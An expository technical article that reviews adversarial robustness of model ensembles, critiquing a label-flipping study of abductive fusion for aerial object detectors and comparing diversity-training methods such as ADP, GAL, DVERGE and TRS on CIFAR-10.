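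Six detectors that all look at the whole image have no such protection, because faint noise reaches every one of them. To limit $k$, the defender would have to prove for each member that no change within the budget can alter its answer. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) points out that a majority vote is safe if more than half of its members pass such a test, here four of six. The ensemble may be safe even if fewer than four pass, because an attacker has to fool enough members with the same image.

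### Three false labels per object

The label-flipping experiment by Leiva and colleagues starts where the guarantee ends, by compromising three of their six weather-trained ViT detectors.

The images come from a simulator. Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, placed a virtual drone at random positions above a virtual city and labelled what it saw as pedestrians, vehicles, nature or construction. They made 1,000 training images for each weather condition and three test sets in which several kinds of weather occur together. Another 12 mixed sets, added later, bring the total to 15. Mixed weather is much harder. An older set of detectors scored 0.67 to 0.73 on the weather they were trained for, but no more than 0.57 on the first three mixed sets. These are F1 scores, which penalise both wrong labels and missed objects:

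$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{correct labels}}{\text{labels reported}+\text{objects present}}.$$

For each object, with probability $p$, the simulated attacker picks three detectors and one wrong class at random and makes all three detectors report that class. At $p=0.9$, this affects nine in ten objects on average, but still only three detectors per object.

If all six detectors label a car "vehicle", an attacker can tie the vote 3–3 by changing the labels from the rain, snow and fog detectors to "nature". The system then uses the label from the most confident detector. If that is the dust detector, which the attacker left alone, the car is still labeled "vehicle", but if it is the rain detector, the car is labeled "nature".

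If the dust detector misses the car, "nature" beats "vehicle" 3–2, and the attacker wins without needing the tie-break. If one of the three attacked detectors misses the car instead, the attacker has no label to flip on that detector, and "vehicle" wins 3–2.

Detectors often miss objects in these test sets. When Leiva and colleagues required at least four detectors to agree that an object was present, the average F1 without any attack fell from 0.64 to 0.46, so many of the objects that the plurality vote gets right are detected by three models or fewer. Three compromised models out of six are therefore half of the members and often cast more than half of the votes, although Leiva and colleagues describe them as a coordinated minority.

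### Fusion by abduction

As an alternative to voting, Leiva and colleagues use abduction, which means inferring the hypothesis that best explains a set of observations. Here the observations are the detectors' labels, and the hypothesis is a list of which detectors to trust for which classes. The approach comes from *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Leiva, Ngu and colleagues, 2025; AAAI 2026). In that version, a person had to devise the cues for the error rules, such as whether a supposed pedestrian is standing on the street. The newer version learns its rules from the detectors' internal features.

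Every detection comes with an embedding, a vector of 1,024 numbers from the layer just before the one that computes the label. For each detector and class, the method sorts the embeddings of the training detections into three clusters and keeps the centre of each cluster as a prototype. One prototype per class might not be enough, since a vehicle can look quite different from different angles. With four classes, each detector has 12 prototypes, which help to recognise mistakes. The idea of keeping several labelled vectors per class comes from *LVP-CLIP* (2024), which uses them to classify images.

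When a detector reports a new object with embedding $e$, the method measures its distance to all 12 of that detector's prototypes:

$$\phi(e)=\left(\lVert e-\mu_{c,r}\rVert\right),\qquad c=1,\dots,4,\quad r=1,2,3.$$

A random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, turns these 12 distances into the probability that the label is wrong. Each detector and class has its own forest. If a detection labelled "nature" lies at a distance of 10 from the nearest nature prototype but only 2 from a vehicle prototype, the probability should be high. A rule then flags every detection whose probability exceeds a threshold as an error. The threshold differs between detectors and classes and depends on how many correct detections the designer is willing to lose.

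These rules work poorly on ordinary mistakes. Averaged over the detectors and test sets, they caught 19% of the errors, and 26% of the detections they flagged were not errors.

The last step chooses which detectors to trust. Six detectors and four classes make 24 pairs, such as "the fog detector when it reports a vehicle". An object receives a label if at least one accepted pair supplies it and no rule has flagged that detection. The method looks for the set of accepted pairs $H$ that solves

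$$\max_H\ \mathrm{Pred}(H)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Inc}(H)\le\delta.$$

$\mathrm{Pred}(H)$ is the number of labels that objects receive. $\mathrm{Inc}(H)$ measures inconsistency, meaning cases where one object receives two different labels, and $\delta$ is the inconsistency budget. In the newer version, the number of conflicts can be at most $\delta$ times the number of labels.

Suppose the accepted pairs have given 100 objects one label each, and the budget allows up to 10% of labels to conflict. Another pair would add eight labels, six on new objects and two that contradict existing labels. That makes two conflicts among 108 labels, well within the budget, so the method accepts the pair. The next pair would add 20 labels, 15 of them contradictory. That would make 17 conflicts among 128 labels, and the budget allows only 12, so the method can't also accept this pair.

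Accepting one pair affects whether there is room for others, so the best combination is hard to find. The exact method writes the problem as an integer program with 0-or-1 variables and uses a standard solver, which took about five minutes per test set. The greedy search took 2 to 20 seconds. It goes through the pairs once, tries several levels of strictness for the error rules, and keeps the version that adds the most labels within the budget. It doesn't undo earlier choices, so it can accept a pair that takes up room better used for a later one. If an object still has two labels at the end, both methods can keep the one from the more confident detector.

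### Scores with and without the attack

The table gives the mean F1 over the 15 test sets. Both abductive methods use the confidence tie-break.

| Fusion method | No attack | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Plurality vote | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Plurality vote, no tie-break | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
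| Integer program | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Greedy search | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

Without an attack, abduction is no better than voting. The 2025 paper, which used different detectors (DETR with a ResNet-50), reported a large lead over voting on the same 15 test sets. Its integer program averaged about 0.47, against 0.42 for the best single detector and 0.20 for a majority vote. This lead is weak evidence for abduction because the vote's score looks unusually low. The vote did worse than the average single detector on every test set, and it may have been scored differently, since accuracy equals $F_1/(2-F_1)$ up to rounding for every other method in the comparison but not for the vote.

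The vote's F1 score under attack matches a simple calculation. The attacker picks three of the six detectors at random, so the attacked three and the other three are interchangeable. If every detector that found the object would have labelled it correctly without the attack, each group is equally likely to have more votes. Each is also equally likely to contain the most confident detector, provided that the attack doesn't change confidence. The vote is therefore wrong on half of the attacked objects, however many detectors found them. Since the number of reported labels stays the same, F1 should fall by a fraction $p/2$. At $p=0.9$, the F1 of 0.64 without an attack should fall to 0.64 × 0.55 = 0.35, which is the measured score.

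Any single detector is among the three attacked half of the time, and the best one falls from 0.55 to 0.31. That is a drop of about 45%, like the vote's, so having six members gives no relative protection against this attack. The vote still scores higher only because it had a higher score before the attack.

If the integer program reports about as many labels under attack as before, its score at $p=0.9$ implies it gets roughly 63% of the attacked objects right, compared with 50% for the vote. It recovers about a quarter of what the vote loses. Its lead over the vote at $p=0.9$ ranges from 0.03 on the set with the most severe weather mixture to 0.10 on several others.

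These results don't support some of the paper's stronger claims. Leiva and colleagues write that the integer program "barely moved" by $p=0.9$, but its average score fell by a third, from 0.63 to 0.42. They also write that it was best or tied on all 15 test sets from $p=0.4$ onwards, but the greedy search beats it by 0.01 on one of the original mixed sets at $p=0.4$ and on two at $p=0.6$. The integer program leads on every test set at $p=0.8$ and $p=0.9$, and it never scores below the vote from $p=0.4$ onwards.

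The choice of settings may also have helped abduction, whereas the plurality vote has no comparable settings to tune. In the supplement, 0.342 is the maximum F1 that the integer program reached with the new rules on the hardest test set, and the same number appears as its score in the main comparison of rules. If the published scores are the best of several settings for the budget and the strictness of the rules, then the settings were chosen using true labels, which a deployed system wouldn't have.

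### One false label out of two

A second experiment uses real aerial photographs of traffic, half in colour and half in infrared. One detector was trained on colour images and the other on infrared images, and both run on every test image. For each affected object, the attacker picks one detector at random and replaces its label with a random wrong class. If both detectors detected the object, this single false label causes a tie.

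Without an attack, the two detectors almost never disagreed about a label. The vote and both abductive methods scored 0.672, slightly less than the infrared detector alone (0.680). At $p=0.9$, the greedy search scored 0.410, the integer program 0.395, the vote 0.376 and the best single detector 0.367. Without the confidence tie-break, the vote's score fell to 0.16, because it gave no answer when the labels tied.

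The methods rank much as they did in the first experiment, except that the greedy search now beats the integer program. The gains over the vote are smaller, at 0.034 for the greedy search and 0.019 for the integer program. Leiva and colleagues call this setting the best case for their method under attack, but the integer program's lead with six detectors is much larger, at 0.07.

The experiment also doesn't represent an attacker who can tamper with only one camera, because the simulated attacker switches between the two detectors from object to object. A defender who knew that only the colour camera was exposed could trust the infrared detector whenever the two detectors disagreed, but that strategy doesn't work when either label may be false.

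### Why flipped labels are easier to catch

The inconsistency budget doesn't show which of two conflicting labels is right. The objective counts each label once, however many detectors output it, so a label from five detectors adds no more to the total than a conflicting label from the sixth. This makes the method less sensitive to a coordinated group of false votes, but it also discards the information that five detectors agree. The method needs other evidence to favour the true label, and the error rules are the obvious source.

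Leiva and colleagues explain the colour and infrared experiment the same way, saying that the rules flag the flipped detections. They don't test a plurality vote that first discards everything the rules flag, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement comes from abduction and how much from the filtering before it.

The simulation gives the filter an unrealistic advantage. It changes a detection's class after the detector has processed the image, and the description includes no change to the embedding. If the embedding stays the same, a car relabeled "nature" is still close to the vehicle prototypes and far from the nature prototypes, which is the pattern the error rules are designed to detect.

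A defender could catch such a flip without prototypes. The detector's last layer computes the label from the embedding, so running that layer again on the embedding would return "vehicle". This mismatch between label and embedding could arise if someone tampered with the messages between the detectors and the fusion system, but an attacker who could do that might also be able to change the embeddings and confidence scores.

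To make the detector's last layer output "nature", an attack on the pixels must move the embedding across the boundary between the two classes. *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis* (2020) reports that attacks usually move the embedding away from the prototype of the true class and towards that of the wrong one. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured this for targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers and found that most of the altered images had internal representations closer to those of real images from the attacker's chosen class than to those of real images from their own class.

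In the earlier example, the attack might increase the distance from the car's embedding to the vehicle prototypes from 2 to 9, and reduce its distance to the nature prototypes from 10 to 3. The label "nature" would then look plausible, so the rules would be less likely to flag it. They might still catch some attacks, because an embedding can cross the class boundary without landing near ordinary training detections.

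An attacker who knows about the rules can aim for such a region. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) broke a CIFAR-10 defence that combined a classifier with a detector of adversarial examples. The attack altered each image until its features resembled those of a clean image from another class, and it succeeded every time. The prototypes are a natural target for a similar attack because distances to them change smoothly with the pixels, even though the random forest's output changes in jumps.

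*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies a different kind of attack, which changes an image heavily while the model keeps its original label. A detector based on feature distances caught all of these attacks at one tested size. When the attacker also minimised that distance, the attacks evaded the detector and were just as successful as before. They evaded a second detector, fitted to other data, equally well. The attacks began to fail only when the attacker gave the distance much more weight. These experiments used a small CNN and a different distance, so they can't be used to predict a success rate against Leiva and colleagues' rules. They do show that a filter can catch attacks designed without it in mind and still miss attacks designed to pass it.

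### What a test on images would need

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) specifies that an adaptive attack has to start from a finished defence, so the defender would first have to finalise the prototypes, forests, thresholds and inconsistency budget. The attacker would then alter an image within a stated limit, and all six detectors would process the same altered image. The test would measure how many detectors were compromised instead of setting that number in advance.

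The attack would have to make enough detectors predict the same wrong class, produce embeddings that the error rules accept, and achieve high confidence in case of a tie, all at once. No single attack is likely to be best on every image, so *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends trying several and counting the most successful one for each image. The plurality vote, with and without the error rules, should also be tested against attacks designed for it. Otherwise, a difference between the methods could reflect which one the attack was designed to defeat.

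The test also couldn't use the true annotations to match boxes or discard phantom objects, as the main experiment did. Discarding phantoms matters particularly for abduction, which maximises the total number of labels within an inconsistency budget. A phantom that only one detector reports adds a label without contradicting anything, so it uses none of that budget, and the method favours keeping it unless an error rule flags it. In the colour and infrared experiment, which counts phantoms as errors, 20.8% of the labels that the integer program reported were wrong even without an attack, compared with 12.9% for the infrared detector alone.

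Separate scores for each class would also be useful. Suppose a detector labels 100 objects, ten of which are pedestrians, and the simulated attack flips 45% of the labels at random. On average, only 5.5 of the real pedestrians keep their label, while 13.5 other objects are mislabeled as pedestrians. A method that ignored this detector's "pedestrian" labels could raise the overall F1 but miss pedestrians, the class that matters most for safety.

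There is also no reason to expect an attack on the image to fool only three detectors. All six have the same design and start from the same pretrained ViT-Base, and attacks usually transfer well between such similar models. If all six wrongly labeled an image "nature", no method that selects among their answers could return the correct label. The inconsistency would also be zero, because all six labels would agree.

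## Experiments in making members fail differently

In a simulation, the experimenter sets the number of members that fail, but under a real attack it depends on how much the members' weaknesses overlap, which training can change. Four methods published between 2019 and 2021 train all the members together and add a penalty to the usual loss. One pushes apart the members' wrong answers, another their gradients, and a third the fragile features they use. The fourth also pushes gradients apart, but encourages smoothness as well. The methods were originally tested on small CNNs, mostly groups of three ResNet-20s that classify CIFAR-10 images.

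### What each method pushes apart

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, wanted members that disagree about the wrong answers. Their method is called adaptive diversity promoting (ADP). Each member should still favour the true class, so ADP sets that class aside and looks at how the member divides its remaining probability. If $\tilde F^k$ is the list of wrong-class probabilities from member $k$, scaled to length 1, the diversity of $K$ members is

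$$\mathrm{ED}=\det\left(\tilde M^\top\tilde M\right),\qquad \tilde M=\left(\tilde F^1,\dots,\tilde F^K\right).$$

For two members, this equals $1-\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between their lists. It is 0 if both members split the leftover probability the same way and 1 if they put it on entirely different wrong labels.

Suppose an attack on a photograph of a dog lowers the probability of "dog" to 40% in both members. If both give 50% to "cat", their average is also wrong. If one gives 50% to "cat" and the other gives 50% to "ship", each member is wrong on its own, but the average is right, with 40% for "dog" and 25% each for "cat" and "ship".

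The full training loss is

$$\sum_k -\log F^k_y-\alpha H(\bar F)-\beta\log\mathrm{ED},$$

where $F^k_y$ is the probability that member $k$ gives to the true label and $H(\bar F)$ is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is higher when the probability is more spread out. Pang and colleagues prove that the diversity term has no effect on the best solution without the entropy term. Members with enough capacity would give the true class 100%, leaving nothing to divide. With their settings for three members and ten classes, their formula puts the ideal probability of the true class at only about 59%. Each member then spreads the rest over three wrong labels of its own, at about 14% each. But the penalty only shapes the answers on training images. It doesn't directly control how those answers change when the pixels change, which is what an attack exploits.

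Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, penalise similar gradients instead. If $J_a$ is the loss of member $a$, their gradient alignment loss (GAL) is

$$\mathrm{GAL}=\log\sum_{a<b}\exp\left(\cos\left(\nabla_xJ_a,\nabla_xJ_b\right)\right).$$

The exponential gives most weight to the most similar pair. With two members, the formula reduces to the cosine. The two models in the earlier four-pixel example already had a cosine of 0. GAL would push it towards −1, where any small change that raises one member's loss lowers the other's. The average cosine among $N$ members can't be lower than $-1/(N-1)$, so larger groups can't reach −1. The limit is −0.5 for three members and −0.2 for six.

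Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, target the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described. (They are a different group from the one behind *TRS*.) They take two unrelated training images, a source $x_s$ with label $y_s$ and a target $x$, and look for a slightly altered source that member $j$ processes as if it were the target:

$$x'_j=\arg\min_z\left\|f_j^l(z)-f_j^l(x)\right\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|z-x_s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

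Here $f_j^l$ is the output of layer $l$ of member $j$. Every other member $i$ then learns to give the altered image its original label by minimising $\sum_{j\ne i}-\log p_i(y_s\mid x'_j)$, averaged over the training images.

With two members, the source might be a car and the target a dog. PGD alters the car photograph until a layer of member A responds much as it does to the dog, so A will probably label the image "dog", although it still looks like a car. Member B trains on this image with the label "car" and learns to disregard whatever misled A. A then trains on an image altered to mislead B. In ordinary adversarial training, each member trains on attacks against itself, which pushes it to give up fragile features. DVERGE lets B keep fragile features as long as A doesn't rely on the same ones, so it should reduce accuracy on clean images less.

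The training method in *TRS* follows from its theorems, which link transfer to both gradient similarity and smoothness. For members $F$ and $G$ it adds

$$\lambda_a\left|\cos\left(\nabla_x\ell_F,\nabla_x\ell_G\right)\right|+\lambda_b\max_{\|\hat x-x\|_\infty\le\delta}\left(\|\nabla_{\hat x}\ell_F\|_2+\|\nabla_{\hat x}\ell_G\|_2\right).$$

The first term is smallest when the gradients are at right angles. It uses the absolute value because its inventors think members with opposed gradients contradict each other instead of being diverse. The second term finds the point near each image where the gradients are longest and shortens them there. The inventors chose it because shorter gradients tend to go with a smoother loss.

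In the four-pixel example, both clean scores were $1.5\varepsilon$, and a joint attack lowered each by $2\varepsilon$. If training halves all the weights but keeps the clean scores at $1.5\varepsilon$, the joint attack lowers each score by only $\varepsilon$ and fools neither member. With the halved weights, an attack on A alone would lower its score by $2\varepsilon$ and still fool it. The second term doesn't compare the two members, so it strengthens them individually instead of making them different.

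### What stronger attacks left

Pang and colleagues reported that ADP raised the accuracy of an ensemble of three ResNet-20s under white-box PGD from 23.4% to 48.4% at $\varepsilon=0.01$, and from 6.6% to 30.4% at $\varepsilon=0.02$. Training took about 10% longer. The ensemble's error on clean images fell slightly, from 6.78% to 6.56%, although each member became less accurate on its own.

The original PGD test of ADP took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so it had little room to correct a step in the wrong direction. *TRS* used 50 steps, each a fifth of the budget, and five random starts, which cut ADP's accuracy to 9.0% at $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 0.1% at $\varepsilon=0.02$. With 1,000 steps, accuracy at $\varepsilon=0.01$ fell to 2.9%. *TRS* credits *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* with the same finding, that ADP fails once an attack runs until it stops improving.

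Yang and colleagues used the same 50-step attack, and their white-box results agree with the other group's to within about one percentage point for the methods both groups tested. The table gives the accuracy of ensembles of three ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10. The TRS row comes from the TRS paper, and the other rows come from Yang and colleagues. For the transfer column, the attackers used ordinary substitute ensembles to make many altered versions of each image, and the tested ensemble was counted as correct on an image only if it classified every version correctly.

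| Training method | No attack | Transfer, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| ADP | 92.8% | 0% | 9.3% | 0.4% |
| GAL | 88.3% | 39.8% | 9.3% | 0.3% |
| DVERGE | 91.3% | 51.0% | 37.4% | 10.2% |
| TRS | 86.7% | 65.8% | 50.5% | 15.1% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 73.2% | 69.1% | 59.2% |
| DVERGE and adversarial training | 81.4% | 75.3% | 71.4% | 59.1% |

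ADP gives almost no protection against an attacker with full access to the ensemble or one who uses substitute models. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that if ADP reduced transfer, attacks made on a substitute model should fail, but they succeeded on every image. With eight ADP members and $\varepsilon=0.02$, the ensemble kept 4.9% accuracy against the attacker with full access and 0.4% against the one with substitutes. The attacker with full access should do at least as well as the other, so Yang and colleagues suspect that ADP partly hides the gradients instead of removing the weakness.

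GAL helps mainly against transfer attacks, the only kind Kariyappa and Qureshi tested. They attacked five-member ensembles using substitute models with the same architecture and training data. At $\varepsilon=0.03$, the most effective of their five attacks reduced accuracy to 8.6% for an ordinary ResNet-20 ensemble and 50.0% for one trained with GAL. Yang and colleagues used more attacks per image and measured 33.3% for a five-member GAL ensemble, so a good part of the gain remained. An attacker with access to the weights can reduce a three-member GAL ensemble to 9.3% using perturbations only a third as large.

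Kariyappa and Qureshi also tried a group of five CNNs with four different designs. Under ordinary training, it kept 10.6% accuracy against the most effective transfer attack, barely more than the five identical ResNet-20s. The attacker's substitute models had the same mixture of designs, so mixing designs gives little protection against an attacker who can guess them. When trained with GAL, the mixed group kept 42.4%.

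The gains against transfer attacks also depend partly on the attacker not knowing how the defender trained the ensemble. When Yang and colleagues trained the substitutes with the same method as the target, but without access to its weights, accuracy at $\varepsilon=0.03$ fell from 51.0% to 23.8% for three DVERGE members and from 39.8% to 13.8% for three GAL members.

DVERGE and TRS are much more robust than ADP to longer PGD runs. With 1,000 steps at $\varepsilon=0.01$, DVERGE kept 35.7% accuracy and TRS 50.2%. These figures are upper limits, though, and the reweighting attack MORA later brought most of the diversity-trained ensembles in its tests close to zero.

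### Low transfer between members is not enough

DVERGE reduces the transfer of attacks between ensemble members, as it was designed to. At $\varepsilon=0.03$, attacks that fooled one of its three members fooled another only 3% to 6% of the time. For ADP, the rate was 60% to 70%, and attacks transferred between two of the three GAL members more than 80% of the time. Yet a white-box attack on the whole DVERGE ensemble at the same $\varepsilon$ reduced its accuracy to 2.2%.

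This is an experimental counterpart to the four-pixel example, in which zero transfer in both directions didn't prevent a joint attack. (Yang and colleagues average the members' probabilities, so a vote might have done a little better.)

The transfer rate between members also doesn't reliably predict how well an ensemble resists attacks made on other models. Yang and colleagues varied how far the altered training images could differ from their sources. When they raised this limit from 0.03 to 0.07, transfer among three members fell only from 8–10% to 3–6%, but accuracy under attacks made on substitute models, which were ordinary networks, rose from 4.2% to 53.2%. At the 0.03 limit, the ensemble was almost defenceless against these attacks, even though attacks made on one member rarely fooled another. Perhaps the substitute-model attacks exploited a weakness that all three members still shared,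 while attacks on the members themselves tended to exploit something more specific.

Another of their experiments suggests that DVERGE also works by strengthening the members individually. DVERGE normally picks a random layer to imitate in each training epoch. When they always used a late layer, attacks transferred less between members, but the ensemble kept only 32.8% accuracy against attacks from substitute models and 31.0% against the white-box attack. Always using an early layer gave 50.7% and 39.3%. The early layers made each member harder to fool directly, which helped the ensemble more than the lower transfer did.

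The size of the gain also suggests that orthogonality alone is unlikely to account for all of it. White-box attacks reduce an ordinary ensemble's accuracy to 1.1% at $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a DVERGE ensemble's to 2.2% at $\varepsilon=0.03$, so the attacker needs about three times the budget for a similar effect. In the linear model with a Euclidean budget, making three identical members orthogonal would multiply the budget needed to fool all three by only $\sqrt3$, or about 1.7. The comparison is rough because real networks aren't linear and the budget here applies to each pixel.

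*TRS* provides the most direct evidence because it tests its two penalties separately. Training for low gradient similarity alone gave no protection against PGD. On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=0.02$, training for smoothness alone left 13.8% accuracy, and using both penalties left 15.1%. On handwritten digits at $\varepsilon=0.15$, the figures were 80.7% and 85.1%. Diversity therefore added 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 points on digits to the accuracy achieved by strengthening members individually.

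The diversity penalty added more against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which balances the size of the change against its success instead of working within a fixed limit. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under this attack was 43.0% with the smoothness penalty alone and 58.1% with both penalties. Diversity seems to help members that are already hard to fool, but how much it helps depends on the attack.

### Diversity or stronger members

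Adversarial training strengthens the ensemble more directly, without regard to how alike its members are. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, it took about as long as DVERGE to train three ResNet-20s on one graphics processor (11.5 hours against 10.5). Ordinary training took 1.0 hour, ADP 2.0 and GAL 7.5. The trained ensembles have members of the same size, so they should also run at about the same speed.

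Adversarial training requires similar resources to DVERGE but protects far better against an attacker who has the weights. At $\varepsilon=0.03$, accuracy under attack was 48.2% with adversarial training and 2.2% with DVERGE. However, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by nearly 17 points relative to ordinary training, while DVERGE lowers it by fewer than 3.

Against attacks built on substitute models, whether DVERGE or adversarial training does better depends on the perturbation budget. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, about 2.5 brightness steps, DVERGE kept 83.2% accuracy and adversarial training 76.3%, largely because DVERGE had higher accuracy before the attack. At 0.02, adversarial training was already ahead, by 74.8% to 69.7%.

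If attacks are rare, DVERGE's higher clean accuracy may matter more. Suppose an attacker with the weights alters a share $q$ of all images at $\varepsilon=0.03$. DVERGE is then right on $(91.3-89.1q)\%$ of images and adversarial training on $(77.2-29.0q)\%$, so DVERGE makes fewer mistakes overall when $q$ is below about 23%. Comparing overall accuracy is a reasonable way to choose a model for sorting photographs but a poor way to choose one for a vehicle, because an attacker would choose the moments when an error does most harm.

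TRS is harder to justify at equal training time. On the same hardware, an epoch of training on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds for ADP, 350 for DVERGE and 1,292 for TRS. Combined with the times from Yang and colleagues, these figures suggest that TRS takes more than three times as long as adversarial training. Its clean accuracy is 9.5 points higher, but its accuracy under the white-box attack at $\varepsilon=0.02$ is only 15.1%, compared with 59.2% for adversarial training.

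Diversity training benefits more from extra members than adversarial training does. Going from three members to eight raised DVERGE's white-box accuracy at $\varepsilon=0.01$ from 37.4% to 56.5%, while adversarial training rose only from 69.1% to 70.9%. At $\varepsilon=0.03$, five more adversarially trained members added only 0.7 points. This suggests that adversarially trained members largely fail on the same images, which fits the earlier finding that attacks made on one such model often fool others.

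Adding members doesn't always make an ensemble more diverse. In a DVERGE ensemble of five, trained with the larger limit of 0.07, 79% of the attacks on one member also fooled a second member, and 48% of the attacks on the second fooled the first. Yang and colleagues don't explain this. In a plurality vote among five, an attack that fools both members gives the attacker two of the three votes needed.

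### Whether the gains add up

The case for diversity is strongest if it improves robustness beyond what adversarial training achieves alone. Adversarial training makes each member harder to fool, and diversity should make it harder to fool several at once. All four groups report some gain from combining their method with a form of adversarial training.

Pang and colleagues found that ADP raised the accuracy of adversarially trained members under PGD at $\varepsilon=0.02$ from 32.8% to 36.2%. That baseline was low, since the adversarially trained ensemble of Yang and colleagues kept 59.2% at the same budget, under a stronger attack than the one Pang and colleagues describe. ADP may therefore add nothing to a stronger version of adversarial training.

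Kariyappa and Qureshi combined GAL with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the members on FGSM images generated using a fixed, separate model. Each accuracy under attack in the table is the lowest across five transfer attacks on five ResNet-20s.

| Training method | No attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| GAL | 84.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9% | 65.9% | 30.5% |
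| Both | 84.7% | 71.3% | 46.3% |

Adding GAL lowers clean accuracy by 3.2 points but raises accuracy under attack by 5.4 points at the smaller budget and 15.8 at the larger one. This is good evidence that the two methods' benefits add up against transfer attacks. Most of these attacks took ten steps or fewer, so a stronger attack might shrink the gain.

Combining DVERGE with adversarial training gives mixed results against an attacker who has the weights. With three members, the combination had 4.2 points more clean accuracy than adversarial training alone and 2.3 points more accuracy under the white-box attack at $\varepsilon=0.01$. The two were level at 0.02, and the combination was worse at 0.03, with 44.1% accuracy compared with 48.2%. With eight members, the gain in clean accuracy grew to 5.6 points, but the deficit at $\varepsilon=0.03$ grew to 8.1 points.

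Yang and colleagues attribute this to the members' limited capacity: a network that uses more of it for robust features has less left for varied fragile ones, and vice versa. When they halved the weight of the DVERGE term in the eight-member ensemble, clean accuracy fell and robustness to larger perturbations rose. In their experiments, diversity mostly lets a defender trade protection against large changes for better accuracy on clean and slightly altered images.

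The figures for TRS with adversarial training are a little more favourable. They count only images that the ensemble classified correctly before the attack. Adding TRS raised white-box accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.4% to 90.7% at $\varepsilon=0.01$, and from 76.1% to 76.6% at $\varepsilon=0.02$. By the same measure, a three-member ensemble combining DVERGE with adversarial training scores slightly below adversarial training alone at the smaller budget, at 87.7% against 89.5%. Shorter gradients and adversarial training both strengthen the individual members, so they probably compete less for capacity. Still, half a percentage point at $\varepsilon=0.02$ is a small gain for a method that is so slow to train.

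Later work has also tried to combine the two with less computation. According to a brief review in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), some researchers train ensembles against attacks from a range of public models, while others use faster, weaker attacks to generate the training images and enforce diversity among the members' internal features. *Two is Better than One* (2025) builds compact ensembles from ResNet-18 or VGG16 networks using one of four diversity methods, including ADP, GAL and DVERGE. For either type of network, the choice of method changed the reported scores by at most 2.3 points, so it may matter less than the rest of the training procedure.

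### From small CNNs to vision transformers

None of the four original papers tests a transformer, and their results may not carry over to one. A ResNet-20 has about a quarter of a million parameters, and a ViT-Base has more than 300 times as many. GAL and TRS include gradients in the training loss, so they have to differentiate those gradients, which takes a lot of extra memory and computation in a large network. DVERGE only has to match the output of a hidden layer, and Yang and colleagues note that their diversity measure works for any architecture. DVERGE would probably be the easiest of the three to try on ViTs.

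Yang and colleagues start from members they have already trained separately on clean images. ViT members often share pretrained weights, which could make diversity harder to achieve because a diversity penalty might have to undo part of what they gained from pretraining. But attacks transfer so readily between ViTs with the same patch size that even a moderate reduction in transfer could be useful.

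The evidence on strengthening transformers individually is better. Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training to a multimodal model's vision encoder and language model together. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, this made results worse both with and without an attack. When they started from an already robust encoder, the same training raised captioning scores by 1.9 CIDEr points and accuracy on questions about images by 4.3%.

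They also examined which robust encoders suit such a system. For each encoder, they learned a linear map from its features to CLIP's, then attacked the combination with PGD limited to changes of one brightness step. Encoders with adversarial pretraining on web-scale images and text kept much of their accuracy on tasks they had not been trained for, while a ViT-B/16 with adversarial training on ImageNet alone did clearly worse. Strengthening transformers effectively in multimodal systems may therefore require far more data than the CIFAR-10 experiments used.

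A defender without enough compute to pretrain six robust encoders separately might build all six members from one, and they would then probably share many of its weaknesses. Applying a diversity method during fine-tuning might help, and the conflict that Yang and colleagues found between robust and diverse features could be milder in a large ViT, which has more capacity for both.
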